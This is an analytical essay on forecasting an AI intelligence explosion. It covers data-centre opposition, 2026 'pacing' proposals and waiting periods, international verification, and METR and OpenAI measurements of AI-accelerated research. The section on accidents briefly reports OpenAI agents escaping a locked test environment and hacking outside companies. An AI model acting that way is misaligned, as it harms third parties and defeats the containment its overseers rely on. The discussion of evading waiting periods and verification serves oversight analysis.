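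A brilliant AI researcher could also use Davidson's method of testing for transfer. It could train forecasters on questions about the next month, test them on questions about the next three years, and keep the ones that still forecast well. That would probably produce much better forecasts for the next few years. It might also improve longer-range forecasts on subjects with well-tested theories, such as sea level.

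If two forecasters were equally accurate at short range, but one gave a 20% chance of a major war by 2076 and the other 70%, an AI could not learn which to believe by further improving its learning algorithms. It would need a good theory of what causes wars, and would have to test that theory on the few major wars that have happened.

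## Institutions, public opposition and deliberate slowdown

Wars, laws and elections also affect whether anyone builds a superintelligent forecaster. People might be able to cause an intelligence explosion but decide not to, which is one of the things Chalmers called a defeater. Technical forecasts often ignore this. Genewein and colleagues, for example, leave out legal and regulatory limits, so their projections describe what could happen if nobody intervened.

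Institutions could intervene before an intelligence explosion by refusing funding or legal permission. During one, they could pause training or restrict how companies use AI in research. Afterwards, they could be slow to adopt what AI had invented.

### Permits, liability and law

Data centres are easy to oppose because they need land, electricity and local consent. On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of what people think of superintelligence. But they could still slow its development.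 In July, Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that the push for a moratorium on data centres was going mainstream among House Democrats.

A company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, or abroad. If local opposition cut the growth of leading companies' compute from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, an explosion would start about ten months later in the earlier example, where automating AI research takes ten times as much compute as companies have now. A national moratorium would cause a longer delay, and it could cap the explosion if the moratorium lasted and the software loop needed new chips.

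Courts can affect the supply of capital, since investors are wary of companies that might lose huge lawsuits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, partly because a company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one.

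Legislation could do more, and it would be popular. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any law must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

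Amodei has compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their powers in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A ban could prevent an explosion only if governments enforced it everywhere and indefinitely. A partial or temporary ban would probably just delay it.

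### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

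Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, did not support him and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open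 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists its terms, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
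| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block both releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing | Models above certain levels of ability can't go ahead without matching gains in safety and security |

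Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to investor pressure on AI companies.

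### What a waiting period would do

A waiting period sets a legal minimum on the generation time of the software loop. Suppose each new model doubles software efficiency and everything except the wait takes no time at all. The wait alone then limits progress as follows:

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Largest gain in efficiency in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67-million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
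| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, efficiency rises about sixfold a year. So even a 90-day wait would allow progress to speed up, though it would rule out the most extreme explosions. A 14-day wait would hardly matter unless training became much faster. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He wants companies to stop rather than slow down.

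Companies could also get around a waiting period. They could make each generation a bigger step, since four fourfold improvements in a year would compound to a 256-fold improvement. Or they could make each step too small to count as "significantly more capable". Ten improvements of 7% almost double a model's efficiency, so a regulator would have to measure the total gain since the last wait. Companies could also keep using the previous model for research during the wait, which would make the real delay shorter than the waiting period.

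Sanders's pause would have a larger effect, but factories might keep making chips during it. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause on training, companies would have about six times as much when the pause ended. The explosion would then start later but might run faster. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

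The pacing principle could cap AI progress. If regulators held models at a certain level of capability until safety research caught up, and it never did, AI would stay at that level for as long as the rule lasted.

Governments can also try to stop one line of research. In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December, their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not announce a pause, though they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing this research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay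 inside one country or a few companies.

### Why companies rarely slow down alone

Sacks's best-known objection is that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he is partly right. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A company two months ahead can pause for about two months before a rival that keeps working catches up.

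Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. An enforceable law could change this by penalizing companies that race.

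An agreement between the companies might also work, but it could be illegal. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Sacks's objection applies to one company acting alone, but a joint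 slowdown may well need the government's help.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, has a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doesn't think its chief executive should decide how fast everyone goes. The speed limit itself would probably help companies far behind the frontier, since they would not have to wait. Testing and auditing could hurt them, because rich companies can afford these more easily. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

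Countries face the same problem as companies, but have a little more time. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If every 90-day wait shortened that lead by the full 90 days, a Chinese company that kept going would catch up after two to four waits. Amodei would extend the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, and wants the two countries to coordinate on safety.

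International agreements have been weak so far. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year.

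### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Each side will keep to an agreement only if it can tell whether the other is cheating. New data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. AI research on existing chips is much harder to detect, because from outside it may look like any other computing. Chan and colleagues warn that companies, which use their newest systems internally first, could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing.

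A fast explosion also gives inspectors less time. If they had a 20% chance each month of detecting a secret research programme, they would have a 93% chance of catching it within a year (1 − 0.8¹²). If the explosion took only four months, that chance would fall to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

Embedded evaluators would improve these odds at a company that admitted them. Chan and colleagues also suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, with ways to pause particular jobs. They want governments to fund research on verifying international agreements, which shows that such verification is still far from ready.

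If verification failed, a country that expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage might threaten or attack it first. A government with strong powers to slow research could also abuse them by holding back every company except a favoured one.

### Slow adoption after an explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the research goes. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they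 hired and trained workers.

They also cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then, but their argument doesn't depend on that number. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, because their mistakes hurt people.

None of this would stop an intelligence explosion. AI research happens inside a few companies, whose staff can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without having to persuade a hospital, an insurer or a regulator. They also know their own work better than any outside customer does. Slow adoption mostly delays the effects of an explosion on everyone else.

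Slow adoption could still slow the intelligence explosion somewhat. Companies that sell less AI have less money for chips, which would slow the chip loops. If Reed is right that AI must learn most jobs by doing them, slow adoption would also slow its learning. Adoption may also be uneven in a dangerous way. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine.

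Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The tournament results from summer 2026 show rough parity, which is consistent with their prediction so far. Even if an AI became much better, governments would still have to adopt its forecasts, which could take as long as adopting any other new technology.

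### Accidents, wars and upheavals

Models of AI progress usually include compute, researchers and algorithms. Wars and accidents are latent factors, meaning they affect the outcome but don't appear in the model. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. Hardly any forecast of AI progress for 2026 would have included a variable for such an accident.

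Each of these events may be unlikely in a given year, but the risk accumulates. If the chance of a major interruption is h every year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% |

Several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, a 2% chance of an accident so bad that governments halt large training runs, and a 2% chance of a political upheaval with the same result. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them in a given year is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 95%. The chance of at least one interruption within ten years is then about 40%.

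These percentages are invented, and there are too few past cases to measure the real ones. Being unsure about them changes the ten-year chance. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, it averages 5%, but the ten-year chance is the average of 10% and 61%, or about 35% instead of 40%. The risks are also linked, since an accident could provoke a ban and a race could provoke a war. They may rise as AI becomes more powerful.

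An interruption would usually only delay an intelligence explosion. If the chance of an interruption is 5% a year, a decade has about a 40% chance of at least one, and an average of 0.5. If each lasts two years, the average delay is about one year. A war might even speed up AI development if governments decided they needed AI to win. Preventing an intelligence explosion permanently would take something much worse, such as a collapse from which the chip industry never recovered.

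### Politicians who hear the forecast

Political decisions are especially hard to include in a forecast because politicians can read it and respond. A forecast of an intelligence explosion is a performative prediction, meaning that it can affect the outcome it predicts. Alarmed legislators might slow AI development, while investors and rival countries might speed it up to reach superintelligence first.

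Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2035 is 50% if nobody publishes a forecast. If legislators react to forecasts more strongly than investors and rivals do, publishing a forecast of F might change the true chance to 0.5 − 0.4F. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 36%. If investors and rivals react more strongly, the true chance might be 0.5 + 0.4F, and the only correct forecast is 83%. A forecaster could know everything about chips and algorithms and still not know which of these two numbers to publish.

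The reaction can change quickly, as it did in 2026. Parekh recounts that Washington dismissed Amodei's September call as a hoax, yet the White House had its own accord with the companies by the end of the month. Laws also tend to change abruptly. If all 100 senators vote, the Senate needs 67 votes to override a president's veto, so a bill with 66 supporters falls short by one. A forecaster might predict the Senate's average opinion very accurately and still get the law wrong because of one undecided senator.

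Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by making conditional forecasts. They could give one probability of an intelligence explosion by 2035 if Congress requires a 90-day wait, and another if it doesn't, without guessing what Congress will do. To do this well, they would need to know how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and AI companies hold most of that information.

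## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine some of that information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the project. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The speed-up depends on how METR analyses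 the index:

| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

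METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The trend was much easier to see with unreleased models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

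### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can therefore examine the index scores, but not METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio has objected to evidence that AI companies commission about themselves. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's control over what METR could publish seems a more serious problem than the free use.

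Anthropic gave a less precise estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in the public version of its August risk report than in the private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

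Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

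On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is partly a forecast, so it is weaker evidence of what has already happened than METR's assessment.

### How much faster the researchers must be

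AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra explains that this is because AI improves through both software and training compute. If each normally accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If research work and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to

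√(research work × experiment compute)

Tripling that pace with the same compute takes nine times (3²) as much research work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiple has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the multiple is now about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

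(research work)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs triple, progress becomes three times as fast. If only research work triples, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than half the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up is below 50%, not 80%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use a separate part of the compute budget.

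A software intelligence explosion would have to run on existing chips, so it matters whether Anthropic's researchers had more chips during the speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the speed-up rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If ρ were −1, unlimited researchers on fixed compute could at most double the pace of software progress, and Cotra's calculation implies that it has already more than doubled. But a ρ of −0.4 would allow the pace to rise more than fivefold. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew, even the case against a ρ of −1 is weaker.

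Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He also notes that if AI contributed little extra work, progress must have come more easily than expected for some other reason, such as better reinforcement learning. That would suggest higher returns to research effort than he had assumed, so doubts about AI's role don't simply make an explosion less likely.

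### OpenAI's uneven results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

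Writing this code could be a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe. Suppose people used to spend half their time on monitoring and half on serving code. Suppose also that the tasks AI completes now take them no time, and that they have to do the tasks it fails from scratch.

| Monitoring tasks completed by AI | Coding tasks completed by AI | Human work remaining | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
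| 79% | 25% | 48% | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 25% | 37.5% | 2.7 times |
| 79% | 79% | 21% | 4.8 times |

Perfect monitoring would increase the speed-up only a little, while raising coding to the same level as monitoring would more than double it. So research could accelerate suddenly when AI overcomes one persistent weakness, even if its average score rises gradually.

Long projects also require AI to succeed many times in a row. With a 46% chance of completing each task, an agent would finish five independent tasks in a row only about once in 50 attempts. At March's rate of 23%, it would have done so about once in 1,600 attempts. Doubling the success rate on single tasks therefore makes finishing all five 32 times as likely. Researchers can correct an agent between tasks, so AI can be very useful long before it can run a project alone.

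The rise from 23% to 46% may not measure the improvement in AI exactly, because researchers decide which tasks to hand over. It could understate the improvement if they give better agents harder work, or overstate it if they learn to pick tasks that agents do well. The tasks in these figures are also fairly short, and choosing a research direction takes the kind of judgement that models did badly on in the *TASTE* tests.

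### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%. This effect was therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration when they published in September, though they report that it has been getting stronger.

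Suppose each point is harder to gain than the last, so that with constant staff and compute, productivity must rise by 15% per point to keep progress steady. If productivity rises by only 9%, each point takes about 5.5% longer than the last (1.15 ÷ 1.09), and after ten points progress is about 40% slower. If productivity rises by 20%, progress is about 50% faster after ten points.

METR's findings don't contradict this estimate. Anthropic could double its pace even with a loop below the threshold, because its compute and staff were also growing and AI was taking over tasks that people used to do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's phrase "lossy self-improvement" describes such a loop well. AI helps build better AI, but friction in the process keeps the gains from compounding into an explosion.

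However, the 9% figure may already be out of date. Sixteen successive gains of 15% would make researchers a little over nine times as productive. If Cotra's guess of a tenfold gain is right, and that gain came from sixteen index points or fewer, Anthropic was above the threshold on average. The comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues relied on reports of how much AI helps engineers, while Cotra worked backwards from the overall pace of progress. But it shows that a modest change in the estimates could reverse the answer.

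Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broader abilities that most valuable work requires. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about the broader abilities.

### Disputed curves

Some sceptics doubt that AI progress has accelerated at all. The technology writer Ramez Naam has fitted curves to the data and draws more cautious conclusions, but critics object to his choice of axes. The choice matters because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. A fairer test is how well each curve predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures of AI capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change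 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports the claim that progress has accelerated, but a new technique can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies.

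Eleven researchers named compute as a limit, and five named data. These were open conversations, though, so someone who didn't mention data may still have considered it important. The sample was also unusual, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had looked for people who had published on the subject or thought hard about it. All the interviews took place before the year in which METR found the doubled pace, so some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

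Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, public models will become a worse guide to how fast AI is being used to improve AI.

### A one-off gain or a compounding one

A company that replaces a slow step with a fast one can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. In the first year, this can look identical to a compounding acceleration, in which each improvement makes the next arrive sooner.

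Suppose Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. If the speedup was a one-off, the next year will also bring about two years' worth, but if the pace doubles again, it will bring four. With the same relative uncertainty as METR's main estimate, the interval would be about 1.6 to 2.9 for a measurement of two and about 3.2 to 5.9 for a measurement of four. These intervals don't overlap, so another assessment in October 2027 would probably be precise enough to distinguish the two cases, though not to reliably distinguish a steady pace of 2 from a rise to 2.5.

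The feedback loop could still be helping even if progress stayed at a constant doubled pace, since AI may have to contribute more and more just to maintain that pace. Evaluators would therefore need to know how much compute and how many people the company had added.

A compounding gain would be more likely if improvements of the same size came at shorter and shorter intervals while research compute stayed fixed, if productivity rose by more than 15% for each index point, or if agents rapidly improved at their weakest tasks. If progress slowed whenever compute stopped growing, or the same tasks kept needing people, a one-off gain would be more likely.

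These measurements may become harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If the pace were doubling every year or faster, an intelligence explosion could also be well under way before a second annual assessment confirmed it.
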